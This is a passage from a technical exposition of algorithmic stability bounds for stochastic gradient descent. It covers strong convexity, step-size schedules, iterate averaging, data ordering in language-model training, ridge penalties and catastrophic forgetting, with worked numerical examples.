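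Strong convexity alone limits how much two models can differ. The gradients at two points u and v of Ω differ by at least γ‖u − v‖ and at most 2L, so Ω has a diameter of at most 2L/γ. Any algorithm, even one that picks its parameters by looking at a single example, therefore has a uniform stability of at most 2L²/γ, which is 20 here. The theorem divides this bound by n, which reduces it to 0.002.

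If the strong convexity comes from a ridge penalty, the bound can be tightened slightly. Hardt and colleagues use an L that bounds the gradient of the penalized loss. But the penalty adds the same term γw′ to ∇f(w′; z) and ∇f(w′; z′), so this term cancels from their difference, and the penalty itself cancels from R(w) − R̂(w). L therefore only needs to bound the gradient of the unpenalized loss. For logistic regression with inputs of norm at most 1, this gives L = 1 for every γ, and the argument no longer needs the projection.

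### Without strong convexity

If the losses are only convex, a step with α ≤ 2/β is non-expansive, and the later steps need not shrink what the earlier ones added. The recursion becomes E δₜ ≤ E δₜ₋₁ + 2αₜL/n, and Theorem 3.8 of Hardt and colleagues bounds the uniform stability by

(2L²/n) Σₜ αₜ.

With the numbers above and T = 1,000,000, this is 100, five times what strong convexity would guarantee for any algorithm and 50,000 times the bound of Theorem 3.9.

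With a constant step size, the convex bound equals 2αL² times the number of epochs. It is useful for short training or small steps. For instance, 100 epochs with α = 0.001 and L = 1 give a bound of 0.2. The strongly convex bound, 2L²/(γn), equals the convex bound after 1/(αγ) steps, which is one memory length, or 20 steps in the example. Contraction therefore keeps the bound at the value a non-contracting run would have after 20 steps, however long training continues.

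Averaging the parameters over the run helps a little in the convex case. The distance added at step t appears only in later iterates, so on average about half of it contributes to the mean, and Hardt and colleagues obtain half the bound that holds for the final iterate. In the strongly convex case, each iterate already satisfies the bound 2L/(γn), so their mean does too.

### Shrinking step sizes

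The schedule αₜ = 1/(γt) leads to a bound of the same order, but it divides the influence among the steps quite differently. A draw at step t adds at most 2L/(γt), and a share t/T of this is left at the end. The contribution of step t to the expected distance is therefore

(2L/(γtn)) · (t/T) = 2L/(γnT),

and t has cancelled. An early step is large and SGD has long to forget it; a late step is small and almost all of it survives. The two effects balance exactly, so every step counts equally. In the guessing example, where γ = 1, the update is w ← (1 − 1/t)w + z/t, which computes the plain average of all the examples drawn so far. Nothing is forgotten faster than anything else, and yet the T contributions again add up to 2L/(γn).

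This holds for any schedule whose steps are small enough to contract. Let Pₜ be the product of the factors 1 − γαₛ over all steps s after step t. Then γαₜPₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, so the sum over all steps collapses to 1 − P₀, and

E δ_T ≤ (2L/(γn))(1 − P₀) ≤ 2L/(γn).

The step-size schedule only determines how this total is divided among the examples. Constant steps assign nearly all of it to examples from the last few memory lengths, while steps of 1/(γt) spread it evenly. A time-uniform bound therefore requires contraction, but it does not require the influence of early examples to fade faster than that of late ones.

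The 1/(γt) schedule has a difficulty at the start, where its steps are too large. With γ = 0.1 and β = 1, the first step size is 10, and such a step can multiply the distance by 9. Only from about step β/γ on, here step 10, is αₜ below 1/β. Theorem 3.10 gets past this initial period by observing that SGD is unlikely to have drawn the differing example so early. The probability is at most β/(γn). If it happens, the proof gives up and uses the largest possible loss, M. If it does not, the two runs are still identical when the period ends, and the oversized steps have done no harm to the comparison. The result is

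(2L² + βM)/(γn),

or 0.003 in the example with M = 1. The extra term is harmless when β/γ is small compared with n. When β/γ is as large as n, it equals M, and the theorem is empty.

A delayed schedule, αₜ = 1/(γ(t + t₀)) with t₀ = β/γ, avoids the extra term. Every step contracts, so the collapsing sum applies from the first step and the bound is 2L²/(γn).

### How tight these bounds are

Zhang and colleagues show that neither the convex nor the strongly convex bound can improve by more than a constant factor unless one assumes more about the data or the loss. Their quadratic losses, in which the twin runs differ along a single eigenvector, have the form

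f(w; z) = ½wᵀAw − y xᵀw,

where z consists of an input x and a label y and all examples share the matrix A. Let v be an eigenvector of A with length 1 and eigenvalue λ. The differing example has the input v in one data set and −v in the other, with y = ½ in both, and every other input is at right angles to v. Nothing but the differing example ever pushes the runs apart, and it always pushes in the same direction. Each step multiplies their distance by 1 − αλ, and a draw of the differing example adds α. The expected distance is then exactly

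Σₜ (α/n)(1 − αλ)^(T−t).

This is the series from the upper bound with 1 in place of 2L.

For the strongly convex case, the paper sets λ = γ, β = 2γ and α = 1/(2β), which makes the factor ¾. The expected distance is 1/(4γn) after one step and rises towards 1/(γn). The paper's lower bound on the uniform stability, 1/(16γn), is conservative.

A one-parameter example shows that the upper bound 2L²/(γn) can be at most four times too large for some losses. Take f(w; z) = (γ/2)w² − zw with z between −½ and ½, and let every z be 0 except the one that differs between the two datasets, which is ½ in one and −½ in the other. SGD started at zero stays between −1/(2γ) and 1/(2γ), where no gradient exceeds L = 1. The two runs are mirror images, so their losses at z = ½ differ by half the distance between them. In the long run this difference is 1/(2γn), a quarter of the bound. In the running example, Theorem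 3.9 gives an upper bound of 0.002 on uniform stability, and the true value for this loss is at least 0.0005.

For the convex case, Zhang and colleagues choose λ = 0. Only the differing example then gives the loss a slope in the direction v, so later steps don't shrink the distance it creates, and the expected distance is (1/n)Σαₜ. To keep the gradients bounded, they extend the quadratic part of the loss linearly outside the region SGD visits, as in the Huber loss. The lower bound is (L/2n)Σαₜ, with L of order 1 in their construction.

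These are lower bounds on uniform stability, which also takes the worst case over test points. The two models disagree about points with a component along v, and in this construction only one training example has such a component. On a fresh example that resembles the others, the models may well have the same loss. Zhang and colleagues remark that practitioners do not commonly see generalization get steadily worse with more training, though the convex bound would permit it. The construction does rule out a better stability bound from convexity, smoothness and a gradient limit alone.

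### Linear models with little regularization

Since linear regression has no per-example strong convexity, Theorem 3.9 covers it only with a ridge penalty (ρ/2)‖w‖², and then the bound is proportional to 1/(ρn). Zhang and colleagues replace most of the penalty with a condition on the data. Their losses have the form g(wᵀx) plus the penalty, where g has slope at most L and curvature between γ and β, and no input is longer than R. For a sample S, let ξ_S be the smallest positive eigenvalue of (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which measures how well the inputs cover the directions they span. The condition is that

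E[1/(ξ_S + ρ/γ)] ≤ 1/(ξ + ρ/γ)

for some fixed ξ > 0. The loss difference, averaged over samples and replacement examples, is then at most 16L²R²/(ξγn). The spread of the data, ξ, has taken over the job of the penalty, which now only keeps the average finite on unlucky samples where ξ_S is close to zero. For the spherical Gaussian inputs described earlier, ξ = 1/5 will do in more than ten dimensions.

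This result is less general than it appears. A function g can have slope at most L and curvature at least γ only on an interval of length at most 2L/γ, so the predictions must stay within such an interval throughout training. Gaussian inputs also violate the assumption that inputs have a maximum length R. The theorem still requires a tiny step size.

If the empirical risk on S is strongly convex, a different way of adding up the steps removes the limit on the step size. Consider a chain of runs from the same start with the same random draws, where run number t uses S′ for its first t steps and S from then on. Run 0 is the first twin and run T is the second. Runs t − 1 and t are identical until step t, at which they separate by at most 2αL, and only if SGD draws the differing example. After that, both use S. If each loss is convex and β-smooth and their average over S is γ-strongly convex,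 the mean-square argument shows that every later step shrinks the root-mean-square distance by the factor √(1 − αγ(2 − αβ)). For α ≤ 1/β this is at most 1 − αγ/2. Adding up the distances along the chain gives

E δ_T ≤ Σₜ (2αL/n)(1 − αγ/2)^(T−t) ≤ 4L/(γn).

Under random sampling, the bound is twice as large when only the average loss over the sample is curved as when every example's loss is. Because γ now depends on the sample, the expected generalization gap is at most (4L²/n) · E[1/γ], where the expectation is over samples. For least squares, γ is the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance, and L must bound the gradients along the runs, which projection, for instance, can ensure.

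*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* drops the convexity of the individual losses as well. With steps 2/(γ(t + t₀)), the root-mean-square distance after t steps is at most

(4L/γ) · (1/√(n(t + t₀)) + 1/n).

The first term comes from working with squares. A quantity that equals α with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero has mean α/n but root mean square α/√n. After about n steps, the two terms are comparable and the bound is again of order 1/(γn).

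### Training loss in place of a gradient bound

L is a worst case over all parameters and all examples, while the gradients that SGD meets near the end of training may be tiny. The same paper exploits this with a weaker notion of stability. Write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample with its i-th example replaced by a fresh one, as before. An algorithm A has on-average model stability ε if

(1/n) Σᵢ E‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² ≤ ε².

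Like the on-average stability of Kuzborskij and Lampert, this averages over samples and replacements, but it compares parameters instead of losses.

The other ingredient is that a non-negative β-smooth loss can be steep only where it is large:

‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2βf(w; z).

The reason is that a gradient step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), and the loss cannot fall below zero. For convex losses, the mean distance between the runs, averaged over the choice of replaced example, is then at most

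(2√(2β)/n) Σₜ αₜ E√R̂(wₜ).

This is the convex bound again, with √(2βR̂(wₜ)) where L used to be. At β = 1 and a training loss of 0.005, that quantity is 0.1. The last link of the chain changes as well, and the expected gap is at most

βε²/2 + ε√(2β E R̂(A(S))).

A low training loss thus helps twice. It keeps the runs close together, and it makes the remaining distance matter less.

The gain appears in the excess risk, the population risk R of the trained model minus that of the best possible model, w*. For convex and smooth losses, with a suitable constant step size and a number of steps proportional to n, the averaged parameters have an expected excess risk of order 1/√n in general and 1/n if R(w*) = 0. The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues gives 1/√n in both cases. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) extends the method to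 SGD with momentum, again without a global gradient bound.

With strong convexity, each term in the sum is multiplied by about (1 − αγ)^(T−t), so only the training loss over the last few memory lengths matters, and a poor start has no lasting effect. But it is hard to combine this forgetting with zero training loss. If every individual loss is strongly convex, the training loss can reach zero only if they all have the same minimizer. A ridge penalty practically rules this out, since it is positive everywhere except at w = 0. The combination arises more naturally in least squares with noiseless labels and well-spread inputs, because the average loss is strongly convex even though the individual losses need not be.

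### Bounds for a single sample

The bounds so far are on the expected generalization gap. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that this may not be enough, because people train with several settings and keep the model with the best empirical error. For the guarantee to apply to the selected model, it has to hold for all the runs at once.

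Full gradient descent makes no random choices, so the high-probability bounds described earlier apply directly. Suppose the stability is 0.002, n = 10,000, the loss never exceeds 1 and the failure probability is 1%. The stability term in the newest of these bounds is then about 0.009, ignoring constant factors. The sampling noise is 0.021, so it is now the larger term.

SGD is harder because its stability depends on which examples it draws. Feldman and Vondrák fix the random choices, treat SGD as a deterministic algorithm, and show that for convex losses the resulting stability is usually close to its mean. This does not hold for large constant steps with strong contraction. Once we fix the draws, the differing example may be the one SGD used last, which can move the parameters by up to 2αL. In the running example this is 1, or 500 times the expected distance of 0.002. The expected distance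 is small only because SGD is unlikely to have used any given example recently.

The schedule 1/(γt), at least in its delayed form, does much better here because it gives recent and earlier draws equal weight. An example's influence then depends only on how often SGD drew it. In a million steps, SGD draws each of 10,000 examples 100 times on average and the most frequent one about 140 times, so the most influential example has only about 1.4 times the average influence. With shuffling, all examples have equal influence.

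Stability does not remove the sampling noise, however strong it is. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy observe that the noise remains even for an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model, since that model's empirical risk still varies from sample to sample. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that the best general bound must contain both the stability term and the sampling term.

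### Faster rates for the excess risk

This limit need not apply to the excess risk, because the excess risk compares the trained model with w*, and when the two are close, the fluctuations in their losses on the same sample mostly cancel. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy make this precise for strongly convex losses with bounded gradients. The mean square of f(w; z) − f(w*; z) is at most L²‖w − w*‖², which strong convexity bounds by (2L²/γ)(R(w) − R(w*)). The noise in the comparison therefore vanishes as w approaches w*. With high probability, the minimizer of the empirical risk has an excess risk of order L² log n/(γn), and for smooth losses, full gradient descent reaches this rate in about log n steps.

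In *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n²)*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2024) prove a bound of order 1/n², up to logarithms, for SGD as well. The rate is plausible because a smooth risk grows with the square of the distance near its minimum, and stability gives distances of order 1/n. But the losses must be non-negative, strongly convex and smooth, with bounded gradients and gradient variance. The minimal risk R(w*) must be of order 1/n, which again means that nearly all examples agree on the best parameters. The sample size must be at least 16(β/γ)² log(6/p) for a failure probability p. For p = 1%, this is about 10,200 examples when β/γ = 10 and about 100 million when β/γ = 1,000.

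SGD also needs about n² steps, or n epochs. The proof compares the twin runs only once each is very close to the minimizer of its own empirical risk, rather than step by step, and uses the fact that the two minimizers are close to each other. Each run's distance to its minimizer falls like 1/√T, so reducing it to 1/n takes about n² steps.

The logarithms also matter. The bound for SGD is of order log⁴n · log⁵(1/p)/n², which is about 0.15 at n = 10,000 and p = 1%, ignoring constants. The older rate for the empirical minimizer, log n · log(1/p)/n, is about 0.004. For the same p, the newer rate is smaller only above roughly a million examples.

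## What forgetting early examples costs

A model with a small generalization gap can still perform poorly, since its loss can be equally high on the training data and on new data. Contraction keeps the gap small but can also waste most of the data. We can calculate both effects exactly in the guessing example.

### The gap and the risk when estimating a mean

The loss is ½(w − z)², where z has mean m and variance σ², and each SGD step takes w to (1 − α)w + αz. After T steps, the example used j steps before the last one has weight α(1 − α)ʲ in w, and the starting value has weight (1 − α)ᵀ. The weights add up to 1.

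To find the gap, let cᵢ be the total weight on example i over all the times SGD used it, and let z̄ be the sample mean. The term ½w² appears in both R(w) and R̂(w) and cancels. The terms in z² have the same expectation and cancel on average. This leaves

E[R(w) − R̂(w)] = E[w(z̄ − m)].

The right side is the covariance of w and z̄. Each example has covariance σ²/n with the sample mean, and the starting value has none, so the expected gap is

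(σ²/n) Σᵢ cᵢ = (σ²/n)[1 − (1 − α)ᵀ].

The generalization gap depends only on the sum of the weights, which never exceeds 1. With α = 1, for instance, SGD returns the last example. This model has zero loss on that example, but the example makes up only 1/n of the empirical risk, so the gap is σ²/n, the same as for the sample mean.

The population risk is R(w) = ½σ² + ½(w − m)², so the excess risk is ½(w − m)². Its expected value is ½σ² when w is the last example and σ²/(2n), which is n times smaller, when w is the sample mean.

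### How many examples the last iterate is worth

Suppose SGD makes one long pass over fresh examples, so that each is used once and the starting value has faded. The variance of w is then σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is a geometric series:

σ² Σⱼ α²(1 − α)²ʲ = σ²α/(2 − α).

The expected excess risk is half of this, ½σ²α/(2 − α). The mean of N examples has an expected excess risk of σ²/(2N), so the last iterate does as well as the mean of N = 2/α − 1 examples. This N is its effective sample size, which is 199 for α = 0.01, whether SGD has processed a thousand examples or a billion.

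Repeated passes don't help either. If SGD draws at random from a fixed sample of 10,000, w fluctuates around the sample mean instead of m, and the sample mean has its own error. After many passes, the last iterate is about as accurate as the mean of 195 examples.

Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017) describe the general case in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*. With a constant step size α and a strongly convex average loss, the parameters settle into a stationary distribution but keep moving, typically at a distance of order √α from the optimum. To prove this, they start two runs at different points, give them the same examples, and show that the distance between the runs shrinks to zero. The contraction that removes the influence of the starting point also removes the influence of old examples, so fluctuations from recent ones never average out.

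For quadratic losses, they also give the covariance of the stationary distribution. If the gradient noise does not depend on w, a direction with curvature λ has an effective sample size of 2/(αλ) − 1, about twice its memory length, so the effective sample size is larger in flatter directions. For the same gradient noise, w still varies more in those directions, but errors there affect the loss less. For small α these two effects cancel, and every direction adds about αs²/4 to the excess risk, where s² is the variance of the gradient in that direction. The excess risk from a constant step size therefore grows with the number of noisy directions, even if the loss is nearly flat in most of them.

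Smaller steps raise the effective sample size but take longer to move away from the starting value. A decreasing step size can move away quickly at first and then raise the effective sample size as the steps shrink. The schedule 1/t, which computes the sample mean, is ideal in the guessing example because the curvature is 1. If the curvature were 0.1 and we still used 1/t, about 37% of the starting error would remain after 10,000 steps.

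Decreasing the step size linearly to zero is less sensitive to the curvature. The weight on an example u steps before the end is close to (αu/T)·exp(−αu²/(2T)), where α is the initial step size. For α = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the weight peaks 1,000 steps before the end, and the effective sample size is about 2,260. The very last examples have almost no weight because the steps are tiny by then, and later steps have shrunk the influence of the earliest ones.

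Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, similarly explain the success of this schedule in language models. Large early steps move the parameters away from their initial values, and smaller later steps reduce noise by averaging over more updates. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, decreasing the step size linearly to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a step size that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

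### Averaging the iterates

Another remedy is to keep α constant and return the average of the iterates. In the guessing example, the average of all T iterates gives the example used at step t the weight

(1/T)[1 − (1 − α)^(T−t+1)].

This is nearly 1/T for every example except those in the last few memory lengths. Each iterate forgets early examples, but every example influences some of the iterates.

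The starting value also stays in the average for longer, with a weight of about 1/(αT). Averaging only the second half of the run avoids this. The table compares the options for one pass over 10,000 examples, with a starting value either σ or 10σ away from the mean. Each entry is the number of examples whose plain average would have the same expected excess risk.

| Model returned | Start at distance σ | Start at distance 10σ |
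|---|---|---|
| Last iterate, α = 0.01 | 199 | 199 |
| Last iterate, α falling linearly from 0.01 to 0 | 2,260 | 2,260 |
| Last iterate, steps 1/t | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average of all iterates, α = 0.01 | 5,100 | 100 |
| Average of the second half, α = 0.01 | 5,100 | 5,100 |

Averaging the second half of the iterates loses about half the data, but it doesn't require knowing the curvature or having a good starting point. According to *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (2020), this method is minimax optimal for least squares on independent examples, meaning that no other method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

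Averaging the iterates halves the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues for convex losses and leaves their bound for strongly convex losses unchanged. With strong convexity, averaging also spreads the differing example's influence more evenly over the steps that draw it. A single draw moves the next iterate by up to 2αL, and the shifts in that iterate and all later ones add up to at most 2L/γ, so the average over T steps moves by at most 2L/(γT). In the previous section's running example, with a million steps, the largest effect of one draw falls from 1 on the final iterate to 0.00002 on the average.

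For losses that are not quadratic, averaging leaves an error that more steps cannot remove. In the stationary distribution, the gradient is zero on average. If the gradient is linear in w, it is also zero at the average w, which is therefore the optimum. Otherwise, the average w can be off by an amount of order α. Dieuleveut and colleagues reduce this error by running SGD twice, with step sizes α and 2α. The leading part of the error is twice as large in the second run, so taking twice the first average minus the second cancels it and leaves an error of order α². This requires a second run and slightly increases the variance.

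### The order of the data

The bound 2L²/(γn) on uniform stability averages over the random order in which SGD uses the examples. With a fixed order, some examples can have far more influence than others. If SGD cycles through n = 100 examples in the same order with α = 0.05, then after many passes the last example has a weight of about 0.050 and the first about 0.0003, compared with an average of 0.01. The effective sample size is about 39, and further passes don't change this.

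For a fixed order, then, replacing the last example changes w by an amount of order α, however large n is. This also matters for the privacy of whoever supplied that example. A random shuffle restores the guarantee by giving every example an expected weight of 1/n. If SGD reuses one shuffle throughout, the guarantee still holds on average over shuffles, but in each run the last example has a weight of 0.050.

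If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected generalization gap does not depend on their order, because their positions carry no information. Here it is still σ²/n, since the weights add up to 1. If the data are sorted, however, the order affects w. For example, if the first 50 examples are all 0 and the last 50 are all 1, w is about 0.07 halfway through each pass and about 0.93 at the end, although the sample mean is 0.5. Averaging the iterates over one complete pass removes this effect. Each example then takes every position in the order once, so after many passes its weight in the average is exactly 1/n.

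*Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* studies examples that come from a Markov chain, so that each depends on the one before. The paper constructs a chain for which the expected parameters stay at least a constant times α away from the optimum, even after infinitely many steps. Averaging later iterates cannot remove this error because the expectation itself is wrong.

Developers of language models often save their best data for the end of training. A contracting run with constant step sizes would give that data the most weight. With decreasing step sizes, as in the calculation above, the greatest weight falls somewhat earlier.

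Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested where such data should go. They first measured fully trained models' loss on every training batch, in the order the batches had been used. The loss on early batches was close to that on unseen data. They then put five billion tokens of code-rich data into one of ten segments of a 50-billion-token run, and repeated this for each segment. With all three step-size schedules they tried, the loss on code was lowest when the data went where the first measurement had shown the lowest loss. In a run whose step size dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place was before the drop.

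Bergsma and colleagues explain the position of this low point through weight decay. The models used AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales the gradient in each coordinate and applies weight decay separately. With step size α and decay rate ρ, the final parameters are a moving average of past updates with weights αρ(1 − αρ)ʲ, as in the guessing example but with αρ in place of α. But these weights alone overstate the influence of early batches. Later updates depend on where earlier ones took the parameters, and an update that reduced a batch's loss early in training may no longer help once the other parameters have changed. They therefore multiply a power of the weight by a power of the fraction of training completed, and fit both exponents to data.

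*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varies the data and the step size together in over 250 runs, with models of 630 million and 3 billion parameters. It keeps the total amount of training and the amount of target data, mainly mathematics, fixed. Putting all the target data at the very end worked best with a constant step size, but when the step size fell throughout the continued training, it worked better to introduce the target data earlier and mix it with general data.

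The paper explains the reversal with SGD on noisy quadratic losses. The target data reduce the initial error in the directions that matter only for the target task, by an amount that depends on the sum of the step sizes used on them. With constant steps, this sum is the same whenever the data are used, and using them last shrinks the noise from earlier training the most. With decreasing steps, data used late get small steps, so moving some of the target data earlier reduces the initial error further. The theorem is for a simplified model, but the experiments agree with its practical implication that the step size should fall only after the target data have been introduced. In all 19 comparisons, the best schedule decreased the step size over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained target data.

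*Puro-2B* (2026), a project to train a small language model cheaply, used averaging to deal with the same conflict. The developers sorted the data so that the best came last, continued from a late checkpoint with a constant step size, and averaged six checkpoints. With a constant step size, the late examples still produce sizeable updates, and averaging removes some of the noise that a smaller step size would otherwise have to suppress.

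### Contraction from a ridge penalty

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, a ridge penalty (ρ/2)‖w‖² makes the updates contract, but it also pulls the solution towards zero. To weigh one effect against the other, let ŵ minimize the penalized empirical risk, let w* minimize the population risk, and let L bound the gradient of the unpenalized loss. The stability bound gives

E R(ŵ) ≤ E R̂(ŵ) + 2L²/(ρn).

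The right side can only grow if we add the penalty at ŵ. The penalized empirical risk is at least as large at w* as at ŵ, and since w* does not depend on the sample, E R̂(w*) = R(w*). Hence

E R(ŵ) ≤ R(w*) + (ρ/2)‖w*‖² + 2L²/(ρn).

The second term on the right bounds the bias from the penalty, and the third bounds the generalization gap. They are equal at ρ = 2L/(‖w*‖√n), where their sum reaches its minimum of 2L‖w*‖/√n.

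With L = 1, n = 10,000 and ‖w*‖ = 5, the options are as follows.

| Penalty ρ | Bound on the gap | Bound on the bias | Sum | Memory length at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.25 | 1.252 | 20 steps |
| 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 500 steps |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.001 | 2.001 | 20,000 steps |

The strong contraction in the first row gives an excellent bound on the gap but a poor one on the risk. The best penalty shrinks like 1/√n, so SGD should forget early examples more slowly as the dataset grows. SGD also has to get close to ŵ, but with a constant step size the last iterate keeps fluctuating around it. Only smaller steps or averaging can reduce the resulting error.

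Hardt and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for convex losses with no penalty at all. They assume that SGD starts within a distance D of the minimizer of the empirical risk and average all T iterates. The expected population risk then exceeds the expected minimum of the empirical risk by at most

(DL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

For D = 5 and the same L and n, this bound is 0.087 after one pass and approaches 0.071 with many passes. The penalty's guarantee of 0.1 is no better. However, the unpenalized bound requires a step size that depends on T, here about 0.00035 for a million steps. If training continues past the planned T at that step size, the stability bound keeps growing. The penalty prevents this growth, which is the main benefit of contraction.

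The bias bound can be very pessimistic for a loss that is already curved. In the guessing example, a penalty ρ changes the sample mean to z̄/(1 + ρ), and the expected excess risk is

½(ρ²m² + σ²/n)/(1 + ρ)².

For small ρ, the bias grows with ρ² instead of ρ, and the best penalty is σ²/(nm²), which is of order 1/n. With m = ½, σ² = ¼ and n = 10,000, the best penalty is 0.0001. The general recipe gives 0.04, which makes the excess risk about 16 times that of the plain sample mean. Penalties of order 1/√n make sense when we know nothing about the curvature of the loss, but they can greatly increase the excess risk when the data determine the solution well.

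### Forgetting earlier tasks

Apart from the language models' special data, all the examples so far have come from one distribution. In continual learning, a model trains on several tasks in sequence and should still perform well on the earlier ones. Models often fail to do this, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the twin-run argument to this problem.

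They define forgetting as the expected increase in the population risk on an earlier task between the end of that task and the end of training, averaged over the earlier tasks. For each task, this increase is the sum of three parts:

- the final model's generalization gap on the earlier task,
- the increase in its training loss on that task, and
- minus the generalization gap at the time the task ended.

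Stability bounds both gaps. For convex losses and step sizes up to 2/β, the final model's gap on an earlier task is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes used during that task. Later tasks don't increase this bound, because the twin runs train on the same data in those tasks and non-expansive steps can't move the two models further apart.

The training loss on the earlier task can still rise. A gradient step on the new task lowers the old loss if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they conflict. For smooth losses, convex or not, Zheng and colleagues bound the total increase by adding up these effects over all later steps. With a constant step size, their bound also has a second-order term, (βα²L²/2) times the number of later steps.

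Their theorems do not cover strongly convex losses, but the extension of the gap bound is short. If every loss is γ-strongly convex and α ≤ 1/β, M steps on later tasks multiply the distance between the twin runs by at most (1 − αγ)ᴹ. The gap on the earlier task is then at most

(2L²/(γn)) · (1 − αγ)ᴹ,

which goes to zero as training on later tasks continues. But the same factor applies to a run that trained on the earlier task and another that skipped it. As M grows, the two arrive at practically the same parameters. The gap disappears because the model no longer depends on the earlier task's data at all.

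In the guessing example, suppose the first task has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, with equal variances. The results below are for SGD that trains on the first task for a long time and then switches to the second with α = 0.01.

| Steps on the second task | Gap on the first task, as a multiple of σ²/n | Increase in expected loss on the first task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
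| 100 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.49 |

The model's generalization gap on the first task keeps shrinking while its predictions on that task get steadily worse. The loss rises because the two tasks' gradients conflict. When w is between 0 and 1, training steps on the first task lower it and steps on the second raise it. One way to limit the damage is to keep training on some old examples. If a fraction p of the later steps use examples from the first task, w settles around 1 − p, regardless of earlier training. Because contraction makes the result depend on the current mixture of data, old examples have a lasting effect only if they stay in the mixture.

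Smaller steps also reduce forgetting of old tasks, but the model then learns new tasks less well. Zheng and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on ten successive tasks of ten classes each. When the step size kept falling across all the tasks, forgetting stayed close to zero, but the average accuracy was the lowest of the three schedules they tried. The guessing example shows the same trade-off with steps 1/t. There, w is the average over all tasks so far, so the tenth of ten equally long tasks moves it only a tenth of the way toward that task's own average. The AlexNet experiment supports the trade-off, but it does not test the contraction argument, because AlexNet's loss is not convex.

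In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish losing information from justifiably revising predictions. They define forgetting as an inconsistency between a learner's predictions before and after an update, and prove that exact Bayesian updating causes none. In their experiments with neural networks, less forgetting did not always mean more efficient training.

The Bayesian version of the guessing example shows when a constant step size is justified. If the mean is fixed and the noise is Gaussian, Bayesian updating gives all examples equal weight, as the steps 1/t do. If the mean drifts randomly by a typical amount τ per step, old examples become less informative, and the best step size converges to the constant α that satisfies α²/(1 − α) = τ²/σ². A step size of 0.01 is therefore right for a mean that drifts by about 0.01σ per step. When the mean does not drift,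 the same step size discards useful data.

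## Losses for which the update does not contract

The time-uniform bound 2L²/(γn) requires upward curvature of at least γ, which many common losses lack. On a smooth convex loss, a shared step may leave the distance between the twin runs unchanged. A step can increase the distance slightly if the loss has a kink, and each step can multiply it if the loss curves downwards. But the generalization gap doesn't have to grow with the distance, and several of these losses have bounds on the gap that don't use stability.

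### Smooth convex losses

For smooth convex losses, the bound on uniform stability is (2L²/n)Σαₜ, and for some losses the true value grows just as fast. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2024), in *Convex SGD*, nevertheless bound the expected gap for unlimited T. They keep the parameters inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions, use steps of at most 1/β, and return a weighted average of the iterates. The expected gap is then at most

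optimization error + C(sR + βR²√d)/√n,

where C is a constant and s measures how much the gradient varies between examples at the best parameters. The optimization error is the standard bound on how far the training loss lies above its minimum. With steps 1/√t it falls to zero at the rate 1/√T, up to a logarithm. With constant steps it levels off at a multiple of α.

A one-parameter example shows how both results can hold. Let the loss be −zw, with w and z between −1 and 1. It has no curvature, so a step on a shared example moves both runs by the same amount. Suppose every z is 0 except the differing one, which is 1 in one data set and −1 in the other. Each time that example is drawn, w moves up by α in one run and down by α in the other, until the two values reach 1 and −1. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, this takes about a million steps. The losses at z = 1 then differ by 2, the largest difference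 possible. The same happens for any n if training lasts long enough.

Yet the generalization gap is R(w) − R̂(w) = w(z̄ − m), where z̄ is the sample mean and m is the true mean. Its expected size is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 here, for any training algorithm. In a typical sample many examples affect w, and replacing one changes w much only if the effects of the others nearly cancel. Uniform stability is large because it also covers data sets in which a single example determines w.

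Hendrickx and Olshevsky's proof replaces all n examples at once rather than one. Let S′ now be a second, independent sample. A run on S is also a run on S′ with an error in each gradient. No error is longer than Δ, the largest difference between the two samples' average gradients anywhere in the ball. If the loss is convex, these errors together raise the averaged parameters' loss on S′ by at most 2RΔ, however many steps SGD takes. The model trained on S therefore does nearly as well on S′ as a model trained on S′. The factor √d enters because the average gradients have to agree everywhere in the ball.

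With R = β = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is 0.1, ignoring constants. The stability bound with α = 0.001 and L = 1 reaches 0.1 after 50 epochs, so it is the better bound only for short training.

Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable. In Hendrickx and Olshevsky's counterexample, z consists of d fair coin flips, each 1 or −1, and the loss adds ½wₖ² for every coordinate k in which w and z have the same sign. If all n examples have the same value in coordinate k, giving wₖ the opposite sign adds no training loss, but it adds loss on half of all new examples. With 20 examples and a million coordinates, we would expect about two such coordinates. A small linear term in the loss makes SGD move in these directions, and for every n the gap of the fully trained model stays above 1/8 if d is large enough. But d has to grow like 2ⁿ, so the example doesn't show that √d is the right dependence.

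### Losses with kinks

The proof that a convex step is non-expansive uses smoothness. At a kink, convexity guarantees only ⟨g, d⟩ ≥ 0 for the difference g between the two gradients, which gives

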